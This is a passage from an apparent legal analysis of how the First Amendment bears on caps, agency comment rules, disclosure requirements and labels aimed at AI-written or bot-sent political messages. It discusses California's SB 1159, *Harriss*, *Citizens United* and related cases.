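The cap counts public replies as messages. It fines only the sender, so Section 230 does not apply. It covers every subject and has no exception like the one struck down in *Barr*. A bus company could still send delay alerts to its followers. A tenants' union could help 20,000 members write, because each member would use her own account. But if Acme Energy used 1,000 bots to reply to 20 strangers each per day, the cap would allow only 200 of those 20,000 replies.

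To get intermediate scrutiny, the state would have to defend the law as a rule against spam. Its lawyers would say that an official can enforce the cap by counting messages without reading them. Acme's lawyers would look for speeches in which legislators complained about fake public support. If they found enough, the judge might apply strict scrutiny instead. The state therefore has the best chance of saving its cap if it leaves out the distortion argument.

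The state would next need an important interest. It could argue that unwanted machine messages waste people's time and bury replies from real people, much as robocalls made people stop answering the phone. Acme would reply that users can mute a bot and that platforms already filter spam. Under *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the state would have to show that the harm is real and that the law would reduce it. The state could probably prove the harm with user complaints and platform data.

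The state would have a harder time showing that the cap reduces the harm. Acme could avoid the cap by paying somebody to approve every message. At three seconds each, approving 20,000 messages would take about 17 hours and cost $333 at $20 an hour. The state could reply that intermediate scrutiny doesn't require a perfect law, and that even a small cost deters spammers who send millions of messages. It could also count every message that AI wrote, whether or not a person approved it. But then a campaign whose staff used AI to draft answers to voters' questions, and checked each one, might have to stop after the 200th voter of the day. Acme would have a good argument that this burdens far more speech than necessary.

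The law must also leave people other good ways to communicate, and the state should win on this point. Acme could still advertise, post on its own pages and send any number of messages that a person had approved. Acme's best reply would be Black's argument that the cheapest channel matters most to people who can't afford the others. In *City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on most signs at people's homes partly because nothing else was as cheap and convenient. But 200 messages a day is about 6,000 a month, which is enough for most people without much money.

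As a rule against spam, the cap would have a reasonable chance in court, though its main weakness is that it is easy to get around. It would do much less to stop bots from distorting how much support a view appears to have, because Acme's bots could still post as often as they liked on their own pages, and the platform might show those posts to strangers.

### The same cap under strict scrutiny

Strict scrutiny would apply if the state capped only political messages or admitted that it was trying to correct how much public support a position appears to have. It could also apply if the state exempted newspapers.

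To show a compelling interest, the state would probably cite *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place. The main opinion recognised an interest in protecting voters from "confusion and undue influence", and Mendez relied on it in the California case. In a brief supporting AB 2839, the Campaign Legal Center (2025), which favours campaign regulation, stressed the government's interest in an informed electorate. A voter who overestimates her neighbours' support for a ballot measure is confused about something that may affect her vote.

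Acme would answer that *Burson* rested on a long history of intimidation at the polls, and that no similar record shows bots misleading voters about what the majority thinks. It would also quote Kavanaugh's 2026 statement that Congress may not decide how much political speech is too much. A judge might accept that the government has an interest in preventing deception, but the cap would apply even if all of Acme's bots carried the company's name and deceived nobody.

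The cap would most likely fail because the state has less restrictive means. The state can't fine Acme for breaking the cap without proving that one company controls the 1,000 accounts. Once it can prove that, it can instead tell the public, or require Acme to put its name on the messages, and readers can discount them.

The state's best reply is that labels and announcements may not work, because readers may ignore the label or the announcement may come after the election. That is possible, but Mendez rejected a similar claim about counter-speech because California hadn't backed it with enough evidence. The state would need the kind of evidence that the experiment with labelled feeds could provide.

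## What may a government refuse to count when the public writes to it?

The model cap would fine Acme Energy for sending too many messages. If the state instead told its agencies not to count those messages, Acme could keep writing without being fined. The First Amendment leaves government much freer to do this than to fine Acme, because Acme's right to speak doesn't include a right to an official's attention.

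### Whom officials must hear

The leading case is *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984). Minnesota law required public colleges to discuss policy questions with their instructors. If the instructors had chosen a union, the colleges could hold these talks only with its representatives. Twenty instructors outside the union sued and lost. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for the Supreme Court that the rights to speak and to petition do not oblige policymakers to listen or reply.

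The instructors also objected that the talks amplified the union's voice. O'Connor agreed that they did, but called this "inherent in government's freedom to choose its advisers". *Buckley*'s rule against levelling does not forbid this, because an official who reads the union's letter and ignores Acme's changes their relative influence without restricting either of them. The First Amendment probably allows a legislature to tell a regulator to read one of Acme's 20,000 letters and discard the rest, even though the legislature cannot stop Acme from sending them.

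Officials still may not punish people for petitioning, and they have less freedom once they open a meeting to everyone. In *City of Madison Joint School District v. Wisconsin Employment Relations Commission* (1976), the Supreme Court threw out a state commission's order that a school board stop letting teachers outside the union speak at its public meetings about matters under negotiation. O'Connor distinguished the case in *Knight* because the colleges' talks had never been open to the public. A file of public comments is more like the school board's meeting, since anybody may contribute. An agency could probably set aside all letters that a machine sent without human direction, but it would be legally vulnerable if it set aside only the ones that opposed its plans.

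A senator has more freedom than an agency to decide which messages to count, because no statute requires her to read her mail. She could announce that her office will count only constituents who answer a phone call.

### One good letter and 20,000 short ones

Federal agencies make most major rules through notice and comment, which requires them to publish a proposal and consider public comments on it. The Administrative Procedure Act, the federal law that established this procedure, entitles "interested persons" to submit "data, views, or arguments". Courts can reject a rule if the agency failed to answer a comment that raised a significant issue.

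The law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, as Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, point out. Suppose 20,000 letters arrive about a rule on gas heaters:

- 19,000 say only that new heaters cost too much. One answer covers all of them.
- 999 add that small landlords will have to raise rents. One more answer covers those.
- One shows that the agency's cost estimate left out the price of new wiring. The agency must deal with this properly or risk losing in court, even if the writer used a chatbot to find the mistake.

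People disagree about whether agencies should pay attention to the number of comments anyway. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) contains the final recommendation on mass comments, which Harold Feld had criticised in draft. The recommendation takes no position on how much the number of comments should matter, and three of the Conference's senior fellows added their own statements.

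Richard Pierce wrote that the number of comments cannot measure public opinion and should not influence a decision. He blamed mass comments on a mistaken public belief that rulemaking is a vote. He noted that broadband companies had paid consultants $8.2 million to generate comments against net neutrality, and he expected firms in other industries to copy them. Randolph May, who had filed comments in every round of the net neutrality dispute for 15 years, said the 22 million comments of 2017 often overwhelmed the regulator's filing system and made it almost impossible to search for useful evidence.

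Nina Mendelson agreed that rulemaking is not a vote, but stressed that Congress had included "views" in the statute. How to divide public land between hikers and mining companies depends partly on what people value, even though public affection for an animal has no bearing on whether it is endangered. She also cited the Coast Guard's decision in the early 2000s to create live-fire zones for weapons practice on the Great Lakes, a plan it later abandoned. She wrote that if the Coast Guard had seriously sought comments, it would have discovered how strongly the public objected. She would treat a large number of comments as a reason for the agency to find out what people think and how strongly.

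Mendelson's view fits the statute better, and it limits the damage a false total can do. An agency that treats 20,000 letters as a reason to investigate will waste some time if most of them are fake, but the investigation should reveal the mistake. False identities are a bigger problem for her view, because she argues that a comment about accessible bathrooms should carry more weight if the writer uses a wheelchair. An invented wheelchair user would therefore distort the agency's evidence even if the agency never counted the letters.

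### California's SB 1159

California has changed the rules for its own agencies. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1159 on September 30, 2026, after final votes of 74 to 0 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The law should take effect on January 1, 2027, the usual date for California laws signed the year before.

The bill's author, state senator Christopher Cabaldon, told legislators that "AI slop" was drowning out real citizens. In his office's press release, *Bill to Stop AI Bots from Flooding Public Comment Moves Forward*, he called the opponents of real Californians "special interest groups armed with expensive bot armies". Associations of cities and counties supported him because city and county staff have to process whatever arrives. The Bay Area Air District, whose board members had received forged emails, also supported him.

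The supporters overstated some of their evidence. The city and county associations wrote that a consultant had used AI to generate the 20,000 emails about the Los Angeles air rules, and that "many" of the supposed senders had denied knowing about them. The firm that sent the emails denies using AI, and three people had made such denials to the air district. The workload is easier to document. Marcum and Paine found that federal agencies published about 46,000 rulemaking comments a year on Regulations.gov between 2000 and 2007, and about 1.52 million a year between 2016 and 2025. The early figures are rough, and the growth began long before chatbots could write such letters, so AI explains at most part of it.

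### Who is a person?

SB 1159 provides that AI systems, autonomous agents and robots are not "persons" or "members of the public" under seven California laws. The laws govern public records, legislative records, state and local public meetings, agency rules and hearings, environmental review and coastal planning. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) has the full text.

Excluding AI from the "persons" covered by the public records law changes very little by itself. No California agency had been treating AI as a person, according to a staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) hearing, which therefore found the bill's effect unclear. Companies are still persons under the law, so a company can request records and have its software write the request, even though the software cannot request them in its own right. The exclusion would matter mainly for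 an AI agent that nobody admits to controlling.

It is also the part of the law least likely to fail in federal court. *Knight* lets officials choose whom to hear, and in *McBurney v. Young* (2013) the Supreme Court unanimously let Virginia reserve its public records law for its own citizens. A state that can turn away citizens of other states can presumably turn away chatbots too.

The main danger is that an official will mistake a person for a machine, or pretend to. The First Amendment Coalition, which campaigns for open government in California, warned that a city could declare an inconvenient person to be an AI and then refuse to release records or list the person's comment. Oakland Privacy, a local civil liberties group, pointed out that people are allowed to speak at local meetings anonymously or under an alias. A whistleblower might have to reveal her identity to prove that she is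 human.

SB 1159 does not state how sure an official must be before excluding someone, and it does not require the agency to tell that person or let her appeal. A person whose comment is left out of the file might therefore never find out. Someone refused public records, by contrast, can already sue under the public records law, and the city would then have to persuade a judge that the plaintiff is not a real person.

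Agencies may use a "disclosure verification tool" to check for AI. The state's AI Transparency Act requires large AI developers to provide these tools, but the committee's analysis describes them as covering audio, images and video, so they would not help with an email. SB 1159 also allows people to write with AI, so the agency needs to know whether a person sent the letter. Even a perfect detector could not show this, because a chatbot's prose looks the same whether or not a person sent it.

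The agency could meet most of the critics' objections with a short procedure. It could assume that every sender is human unless it has specific evidence otherwise, such as 500 messages from one address in a minute. It could then write to that address and restore the messages if a person replied with a plausible explanation. It would not need to ask anyone else for identification.

### How much participation is ordinary?

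The committee added a clause in June to protect people who write with AI, including people with disabilities. Under the clause, the law does not prohibit a person from using AI for her own dealings with government if the volume and frequency of those dealings are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".

This clause is oddly drafted. It makes an exception to a ban, but the sections that contain it define who counts as a person and don't prohibit anything. The legislature probably meant that an agency may treat messages above the ordinary volume as machine-generated and ignore them. But this isn't explicit in SB 1159, and a judge could reasonably hold that a human being is a person no matter how often she writes.

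If agencies do apply the clause as a limit, they will have trouble deciding where that limit falls. Suppose a reporter uses AI to send the same records request to all 58 California counties in one afternoon, which is normal for a reporter but would be bizarre for most other people. The First Amendment Coalition had raised almost exactly this case before the committee added the clause, and the new wording worsens the reporter's position because it makes volume matter. The clause also leaves unclear whether officials should count all 58 requests together or only the one sent to their own county.

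A clause that protects ordinary participation would cover a retired teacher who writes to the mayor once about a school closure. It may not cover her if she uses a chatbot to respond to each of the 40 documents in the school district's file, because an ordinary resident would write far less, even though she may have something useful to add about every document. Before AI, only people with plenty of free time or a lawyer could respond in that much detail, and the clause partly preserves their advantage.

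The vagueness could also create a constitutional problem. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on "political" clothing in polling places. Minnesota could restrict what people wore there, but election workers had no sensible way to decide which shirts were political. An official who can decide that a critic writes too often has similar discretion. The comparison is imperfect, because Minnesota could penalise voters who defied the ban, while SB 1159 only lets an agency ignore people. A stated limit, such as 50 comments on one proposal in a week, would remove most of the difficulty.

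Some of the law's language sounds like the antidistortion argument. The legislature warned in its findings that automated messages would "drown out genuine human participation". Cabaldon said that public comment is "not for sale in California", which is close to Marshall's complaint about corporate treasuries. But the clause compares a person's activity with an ordinary person's, not with how many people agree with her, so a volunteer may send no more letters for a cause that 90 per cent of residents support than for one that 2 per cent support.

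The clause also seems to leave organised campaigns alone. If 20,000 members of a tenants' union each send one letter that AI helped them write, no member has sent an unusual number. The clause affects people who send hundreds of messages in their own names. Officials can see that these messages all come from one person, so the messages hardly distort apparent support. They do take up staff time, and in practice the clause is a way to limit that workload.

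An agency could still apply the clause in a way that is closer to *Austin*. Officials might add the tenants' letters together, decide that 20,000 is too many for a movement of that size, and set them aside. This would be hard to reconcile with the clause's reference to "the person's own engagement". *Knight* suggests that the First Amendment would not require officials to listen, so the tenants would have to rely on state law to have the agency consider their comments. They would still be much better off than the Michigan Chamber of Commerce, which faced a felony charge for buying an advertisement aimed at voters, because they could go on telling voters whatever they liked.

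### A ban on pretending that somebody wrote

The committee's other addition bars anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a human being attended an agency's meeting, sent it information or otherwise dealt with it. This is the best part of SB 1159 because it covers both stolen and made-up names, does not limit the number of letters, and applies only to messages to government, where courts have been most willing to let states punish lies. It should also allow pseudonyms, since someone who signs a single letter with a pen name is still a real person writing to the agency.

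The ban has gaps, however. It applies only to people who use AI, so a consultant who forges letters by hand, or with a simple program that fills names into a template, does not break it. The legislature had no good reason for this distinction, since the agency suffers the same harm either way. The ban also requires that a person act "knowingly," so it may not cover a sponsor who never asks its contractor where the names come from.

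SB 1159 also sets no fine or prison term for breaking the ban, gives no agency the job of enforcing it, and does not mention lawsuits by the people whose names were used. Prosecutors might be able to use California's unfair competition law, which lets them seek up to $2,500 for each unlawful business practice. If a court treated every letter as a separate violation, a consulting firm that forged 400 of them could owe $1 million. But that law is aimed at business practices, so it is doubtful that prosecutors could use it against a lone activist who forged letters for a cause. Without an express penalty, the ban's most reliable effect may be to give agencies a clear reason to discard a letter once they know it is forged.

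### Counting each argument once

Agencies can reduce the work of handling mass comments without deciding which commenters are human. The Administrative Conference recommended in 2021 that the General Services Administration, which runs Regulations.gov, give agencies a common tool for grouping identical or nearly identical comments. An agency could then post one example from each group and report how many copies it had received. Everyone could still make their argument, but staff wouldn't have to read 20,000 copies of it.

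AI makes the grouping harder, because a sponsor can use it to word every letter differently. Software that compares wording might report 20,000 unique comments where a person would see the same two complaints. Language models can sort letters by meaning instead, and several federal agencies are using or testing AI to manage comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to analyse them, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists. In the same summary, former officials warn that courts could overturn rules made this way. A model could also file the letter about missing wiring costs under "heaters are too expensive", where nobody reads it. Staff could reduce that risk by reading a random sample from every group, along with any letter that contains figures or cites evidence.

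The Conference's advice on forged comments has held up better. It recommended that people be able to have their names removed from comments they never sent, even after the comment deadline. It also recommended that an agency that relies on something in a forged comment publish a version without the name. This keeps a good argument on the record and removes the false attribution, which seems right, because whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on who submitted it.

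The Conference's advice on computer-generated comments now needs rewriting. It defined these as comments whose substance comes from software rather than a human, and wanted agencies to flag them or store them separately where feasible. In 2021 that definition mostly covered comments from bots. Today it could include a letter that a chatbot wrote at a tenant's request and that she read carefully before sending. Flagging her letter alongside a bot's would encourage officials to discount it and other people to hide their use of AI.

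Petitions also complicate the published totals. The Conference wanted totals to include every copy of a mass comment, but it also suggested that organisers file one comment with many signatures. The Regulations.gov form no longer asks how many people a comment represents. This closed the loophole that Marcum and Haddad tested, but a petition with 5,000 real signatures presumably now adds only one to the total. The site could solve this by publishing separate totals for submissions and for signatures that the agency has checked, leaving the second blank until the check is complete.

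Grouping does not help against a sponsor who uses AI to produce many different arguments. Suppose Acme submits 500 distinct technical objections, each plausible enough that the agency's lawyers want a written answer. At two hours each, the answers would take 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks for one employee. Acme could delay the rule by months without inventing supporters or misrepresenting public opinion. Agencies need to answer only significant points, but someone has to read all 500 objections to identify them. Some may also be correct, and the agency benefits from receiving those. A page limit for each commenter, with exceptions for good reason, would make Acme choose its best objections and would treat AI-written and human-written comments alike.

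The Conference is now returning to the subject with a project on how agencies receive, analyse and answer comments, including with AI (Notice & Comment, *ACUS Update*, 2026). In October 2026 it asked the public to submit ideas by December 28 (PolicyRisk, *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions*, 2026). The full Conference is due to consider the resulting recommendations in December 2027 or June 2028. The project description published in April does not mention how much weight agencies should give to the number of comments.

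## Which disclosure rules could survive in court?

An agency that sorts 20,000 letters by argument may still not know who arranged for them. A legislature can require the sponsor to identify itself, and courts accepted that kind of law long before *Austin*.

### An "artificially stimulated letter campaign"

*United States v. Harriss*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1954, concerned a campaign to raise the prices of farm commodities. Federal prosecutors had charged three men and a Texas company under a 1946 law that required lobbyists to register with Congress and report their finances. Prosecutors alleged that some of the unreported money was used to pay people to speak to members of Congress in person, and some to persuade groups and individuals to write to those members.

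Chief Justice Earl Warren, writing for five of the eight justices who took part, upheld the law. He feared that "the voice of the people may all too easily be drowned out" by interest groups "masquerading as proponents of the public weal". He reasoned that members of Congress could not investigate every pressure on them, so Congress could demand to know who was paying. Warren listed an "artificially stimulated letter campaign" among the pressures Congress had wanted to expose. The congressional reports on the bill had described the organizers of such campaigns as lobbyists who never visit the Capitol but prompt letters and telegrams from all over the country.

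Warren worried that lawmakers would mistake an interest group for the public, a concern that fits AI-written letters better than Marshall's in *Austin*. His remedy was also milder, since the 1946 law let lobbyists arrange as many letters as they liked.

Warren answered the complaint that the law was too vague by reading it narrowly. Under his reading, it applied only to people who collected or received money, and only if one of their main purposes was to influence legislation by communicating directly with Congress. Justice Robert Jackson objected that this exempted anyone who spent their own money. Acme Energy could have paid for 20,000 letters out of its revenue and reported nothing, though the consultant it hired would probably have had to report. Justice William Douglas thought the law was too vague to enforce, but he agreed that Congress could expose the "real principals" behind people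 who claim to speak for the public.

### Why the worry survived as a reason for disclosure

The justices who rejected limits on corporate speech kept disclosure rules. When Justice Powell struck down Massachusetts's limit in *Bellotti*, he added in a footnote that a state may require advertisements to identify their source so that people can evaluate the arguments.

In *Citizens United*, eight justices upheld two disclosure rules for broadcast advertisements that named a federal candidate shortly before an election. Each advertisement had to state who was responsible for it, and anyone who spent more than $10,000 a year on them had to file a report. Kennedy applied exacting scrutiny. He wrote that transparency lets voters "give proper weight to different speakers and messages", and he cited *Harriss* to show that Congress may make lobbyists register even though it cannot ban lobbying. Clarence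 Thomas, the only justice to dissent on disclosure, described threats against donors to California's 2008 campaign against same-sex marriage and doubted that courts could protect such donors in time.

Kennedy called it "irrelevant" that a company's spending may not match public support for its ideas, but he meant that the mismatch does not justify limiting the spending. Voters may still want to know about it. Disclosure lets them decide how much weight a speaker should have, instead of the government deciding for them by setting a limit. Kavanaugh relied on the same difference in 2026 when he preferred disclosure to limits on the quantity of speech.

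In *Buckley v. American Constitutional Law Foundation* (1999), another Colorado petition case, the Supreme Court struck down rules that made petition circulators wear name badges and made sponsors report how much they paid each circulator. But it approved of making sponsors disclose their own names and total spending, as a check on rich interest groups. A state can therefore more easily require disclosure of a campaign's sponsors than of everyone who helped.

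### The cases on the other side

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio. Some carried her name, and others were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 because its law required campaign literature to name whoever was responsible for it.

In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled seven to two for Margaret McIntyre. Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, called his test "exacting scrutiny" but applied something close to strict scrutiny. He held that Ohio's interest in informing voters did not justify making McIntyre put her name on her leaflet. He distinguished the leaflet from a report of campaign spending, which he thought reveals less about a person because spending, as a form of speech, is "less specific, less personal, and less provocative than a handbill".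 McIntyre's plural signature made her look like a group, but Stevens did not treat that as a reason to make her identify herself. A rule against false impressions of support therefore has to allow for a lone author who writes "we".

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) makes it harder for governments to require speakers to make disclosures. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, most of which opposed abortion, to tell clients about free or cheap abortions elsewhere. Unlicensed centres had to state in their advertisements that they were unlicensed. The Supreme Court blocked both rules by five votes to four. Justice Thomas wrote that laws compelling speech are content-based and ordinarily face strict scrutiny, with an exception for some factual and uncontroversial statements about a business's own services. The rule for unlicensed centres was too burdensome even under the more lenient test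 for such statements. For example, a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages.

*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) tightened the test for reports that go only to the government. California collected the names of large donors from about 60,000 charities a year to investigate fraud. It rarely used the names for that purpose, and it had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms online. Six justices struck down the requirement. Roberts wrote that exacting scrutiny requires narrow tailoring but not the least restrictive means. He objected to a "dragnet" that collected donor names from every charity in case a few proved useful.

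The Supreme Court ruled again on donor disclosure in April 2026. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed donor information from First Choice, an anti-abortion pregnancy centre, while investigating whether it had misled people. The justices held unanimously that the subpoena burdened the centre's freedom of association even though no court had yet enforced it (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, 2026). First Choice could therefore sue in federal court without waiting for a state court to order it to comply, according to Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026).

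Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *9-0 Supreme Court Again Recognizes Disclosure Harms the Freedom of Association* (2026) connects the ruling on New Jersey's subpoena to the group's own 2021 victory. The connection is fair, but the justices did not hold the subpoena unconstitutional. WHYY's *Supreme Court sides with N.J. anti-abortion center* calls the result a procedural victory. The ruling mostly affects timing, because a state that demands names must now expect to defend the demand almost immediately.

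After Russia interfered in the 2016 election, Maryland required large websites, including newspapers' sites, to publish details of the political advertisements they carried and keep records for state inspectors. In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, blocked the law as it applied to the newspapers that had sued. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson reasoned that a website has little stake in any one political advertisement and may stop accepting them, as Google did in Maryland. The law also fitted the problem badly, since the Russian operation had relied heavily on unpaid posts. A state that wants to know who is behind a campaign should require the sponsor to disclose it.

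### Sponsor reports and "paid for by" lines

Under these cases, rules requiring sponsor reports are the most likely to survive in court, followed closely by rules requiring "paid for by" lines. Mandatory bot labels are less likely to survive, and mandatory AI labels on political advertisements are the least likely.

A sponsor report goes to a public office, so it doesn't change the message. It also has the most direct precedent, since *Harriss* concerned letters prompted by paid campaigns. Federal appeals courts upheld state reporting rules for this kind of campaign in Minnesota in 1985 and in Florida in 1996. In 2009 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld a rule that lobbying coalitions must name the organisations that fund and help direct them, and said the rule would survive even strict scrutiny.

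The main gap is in federal legislation. In 1995 Congress replaced the law at issue in *Harriss* with one that does not treat urging the public to write as lobbying. In 2007 the Senate voted 55 to 43 to drop a proposal that would have required paid grassroots campaigns to report. California, by contrast, requires a report from anyone who spends $5,000 in a quarter to influence state legislation or state agencies' rules, including money spent urging other people to write.

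A "paid for by" line is slightly riskier because it takes up part of the message, but courts have tended to uphold such lines on paid advertisements. Since the 2021 ruling on donor lists, the First Circuit has let Rhode Island require some political advertisements to name the sponsor's five largest donors. The Ninth Circuit has let San Francisco require committees to name their largest contributors and, if a contributor is itself a committee, that committee's largest donors. Rules like San Francisco's make it harder for Acme to hide its funding behind a group called Neighbours for Warm Homes.

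Payments to individuals are a newer problem. California and Texas require people paid to post about politics to disclose the payment, but California's regulator has had to seek a court order to make them comply, which can take months. Associated Press' *California lawmakers vote to increase transparency over influencers' paid political posts* (2026) reports that a bill passed by the state Senate in August 2026 would let the regulator fine them up to $5,000 per violation. Requiring disclosure is sensible here because readers may think an influencer's post is unpaid opinion.

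The disclosure line would be harder to defend in court for letters from willing citizens. If a tenant had to end her letter to the mayor with "arranged by the tenants' union", the state would be adding words to her own political message, much as Ohio did to McIntyre's. The state could instead require the union to report the campaign. Acme's thousand bot accounts don't raise this problem, because they have no independent authors whose messages the line would alter.

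### California's bot law

Since July 2019, California has restricted the undisclosed use of bots to influence sales or votes. The law defines a bot as an online account where all or almost all of the actions or posts are "not the result of a person". It applies only on platforms with at least ten million monthly visitors in the United States, and a user can avoid liability by disclosing that the account is a bot.

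The intent requirement is hard to meet. The user must intend to mislead someone about the bot's artificial identity, for the purpose of knowingly deceiving that person "about the content of the communication", in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. According to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute soon after the law took effect, it is unclear whether this is one intent requirement or two.

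This ambiguity about "content" matters for invented supporters. Suppose one of Acme's bots poses as a local nurse and accurately states what a new heater costs. Acme may have broken the law if "content" includes the claim to be a nurse. If it means only what the bot said about heaters, which was true, Acme may have no legal duty to label the bot. The law also covers only votes in elections, so it would not apply if the bot were trying to influence an air board.

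The narrowness of California's bot law helps it in court. The Knight essay argues that a broader law would cover parody accounts, scheduled posts and people who dictate their posts with voice software. Some platforms ban bots, so a mandatory label could get an account deleted. People wrongly flagged as bots might have to prove who they are, which would end their anonymity. An early version of California's bill would have made platforms investigate reports of suspected bots within 72 hours, and the essay warns that people would have used such reports to silence opponents. The legislature dropped that requirement, and the essay treats the final law as a possible model.

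*I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the *Houston Law Review*, predicts that California's bot-labeling law will survive in court. It argues that the law regulates a method of communication rather than a viewpoint, and that a bot label reveals less than a donor report because it doesn't name who controls the bot. The argument about viewpoint is right, but the law is still content-based because it covers posts about elections and sales but not other subjects. The author recognizes this risk and suggests dropping the political part of the law and extending the commercial part to bots that deceive people for advertising revenue.

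*Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988) is a better precedent for a bot label. The Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina rule that required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of earlier donations had reached charities. But it said the state could still require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals, and could publish their financial reports itself. "I am a bot" is similar to "I am a professional fundraiser", since both are short facts about the speaker that listeners would probably want to know. No court seems to have decided whether California's bot law satisfies the First Amendment, but a narrow bot label has a good chance of surviving.

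A bot label doesn't correct a false count of supporters unless it names the sponsor. For paid political accounts, the law on "paid for by" disclaimers supports requiring the sponsor's name.

### Labels that say AI made the advertisement

Campaigns across the United States spent more than $137 million on AI-generated imagery in 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence flourished in California election advertising* (Amos, 2026). California's AB 2355, which took effect in January 2025, requires political committees to state on an advertisement that AI generated or substantially altered its images, audio or video. It is much milder than AB 2839, the law that Mendez struck down, because it applies to committees rather than to everyone who shares a video. It also covers flattering advertisements as well as hostile ones. The suits over California's deepfake laws did not challenge AB 2355.

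Courts elsewhere have objected to AI labels. Lyons explains that Mendez objected to the label in AB 2839 as well as the ban, because the label drowned out the speaker's message. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'* (2025) reports that he thought the law both censored and compelled speech. His 2024 preliminary order left the rule for audio-only messages in force, according to The Washington Stand, but his final order struck that down too. The compliance firm State and Federal Communications (2026) explains that in Hawaii, Park also treated a mandatory disclaimer as compelled speech that would change the meaning of a parody.

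Montana's law was closer to a pure labelling rule. It allowed campaigns to run AI-generated material about a candidate or party in the 60 days before an election, but required a disclaimer if the purpose was to injure the subject's reputation or otherwise deceive voters. Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, ran a political committee that used AI images on its mailers. One image showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump, to criticise support for a higher fuel tax, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026).

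In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters found that Montana's deepfake law probably violates the First Amendment (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies* (Manney, 2026) reports that viewpoint discrimination was a central concern, which is unsurprising because the law singled out attacks. The order protects only Bartel and his committee (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, 2026), so Montana can still enforce the law against others.

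An exemption for satire does not fully protect satirists if officials can investigate them before deciding whether it applies. In March 2026 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on deceptive AI depictions of candidates in the 90 days before an election, with an exemption for satire and parody. That June the state's attorney general demanded documents from the creator of a video in which a Republican challenger scoops up Congresswoman Becca Balint with a backhoe and drops her into a dumpster, Seven Days reported. A judge blocked the investigation in September, according to *Democrat AG Targeted a Content Creator for Bashing Leftist Candidate* (Charles, 2026). The First Choice ruling should make it easier for others who receive such demands to get into federal court.

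More court decisions are likely. The Babylon Bee's *Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Supporting Memorandum* (2026) asks a federal court to block New Mexico's disclaimer rule, which the site calls "government-scripted". The Ninth Circuit is considering a related question in xAI's challenge to a California law that makes AI developers describe their training data. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a trial judge refused to block that law in March 2026 but said xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning in the end.

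AB 2355 has a better chance than the laws in Montana and Vermont because it treats praise and criticism alike. California would compare its label with the sponsor lines in *Citizens United*. A challenger would answer that those lines identify the speaker, while an AI label describes the speaker's tools, and that *NIFLA* makes strict scrutiny the normal test for compelled statements. The state would also have to show what the label achieves, since most viewers can recognize some AI images as unreal without one. *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (The Mercury News, 2026) describes an advertisement in California's 2026 race for governor that showed Gavin Newsom operating a robotic party machine that picks his successor.

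Labeling an advertisement as AI-made gives viewers almost no information about how many people support its message, because the advertisement comes from one committee whether it was made with AI or with actors.

### A model sponsor report

The safest kind of rule is also the most useful against false impressions of support, so it is worth drafting one:

> Anyone who spends more than $1,000 in 90 days to have more than 1,000 messages about a pending decision sent to a public body in other people's names must report to that body within two working days of passing both figures. They must update the report weekly until the decision. The report must state who paid for the campaign, including anyone who gave $5,000 or more for it; whether the campaign used AI to write the messages or vary their wording; how many messages it arranged; and how it obtained each sender's consent. The sponsor must keep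 a dated record of each consent for two years. The public body may inspect the records of up to 100 randomly chosen senders and must keep those records confidential.

The two thresholds exempt most small speakers. McIntyre would not have to report, because she handed out her own leaflets to voters. Neither would a retired teacher who writes to the mayor in her own name about every document in a school closure file. A parish group that spends $300 on 2,000 postcards is under the spending threshold.

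A disclosure rule with a low spending threshold can fail in court. In *Sampson v. Buescher* (2010), a federal appeals court ruled for Colorado neighbours fighting their area's annexation to a town. The state's reporting rules applied once a group had raised or spent $200, and the court found that the burden of complying approached or exceeded the value of what the neighbours had put into their campaign. The model rule's $1,000 threshold might face a similar objection, but the rule also requires more than 1,000 messages before it applies, and the report would fit on one page. A $5,000 threshold would miss the sponsor who pays $1,760 for 20,000 AI-written letters and sends them without a consultant.

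Under exacting scrutiny, the state would first need an important interest. It could cite the one recognized in *Harriss*, helping officials evaluate the pressure on them, without arguing that any cause has too many letters. It could also cite its interest in detecting forged letters, since the Supreme Court accepted a similar interest for petitions in *Doe v. Reed*.

The state would then have to connect each item to those interests. The funder's name is the easiest to defend. When 20,000 emails reached the South Coast air board, the consultant behind them would not tell reporters who had paid. Under this rule, the board would have been entitled to know before it voted. The number of messages is almost as easy to defend, because officials could see from it that 20,000 apparently separate emails came from one organised effort.

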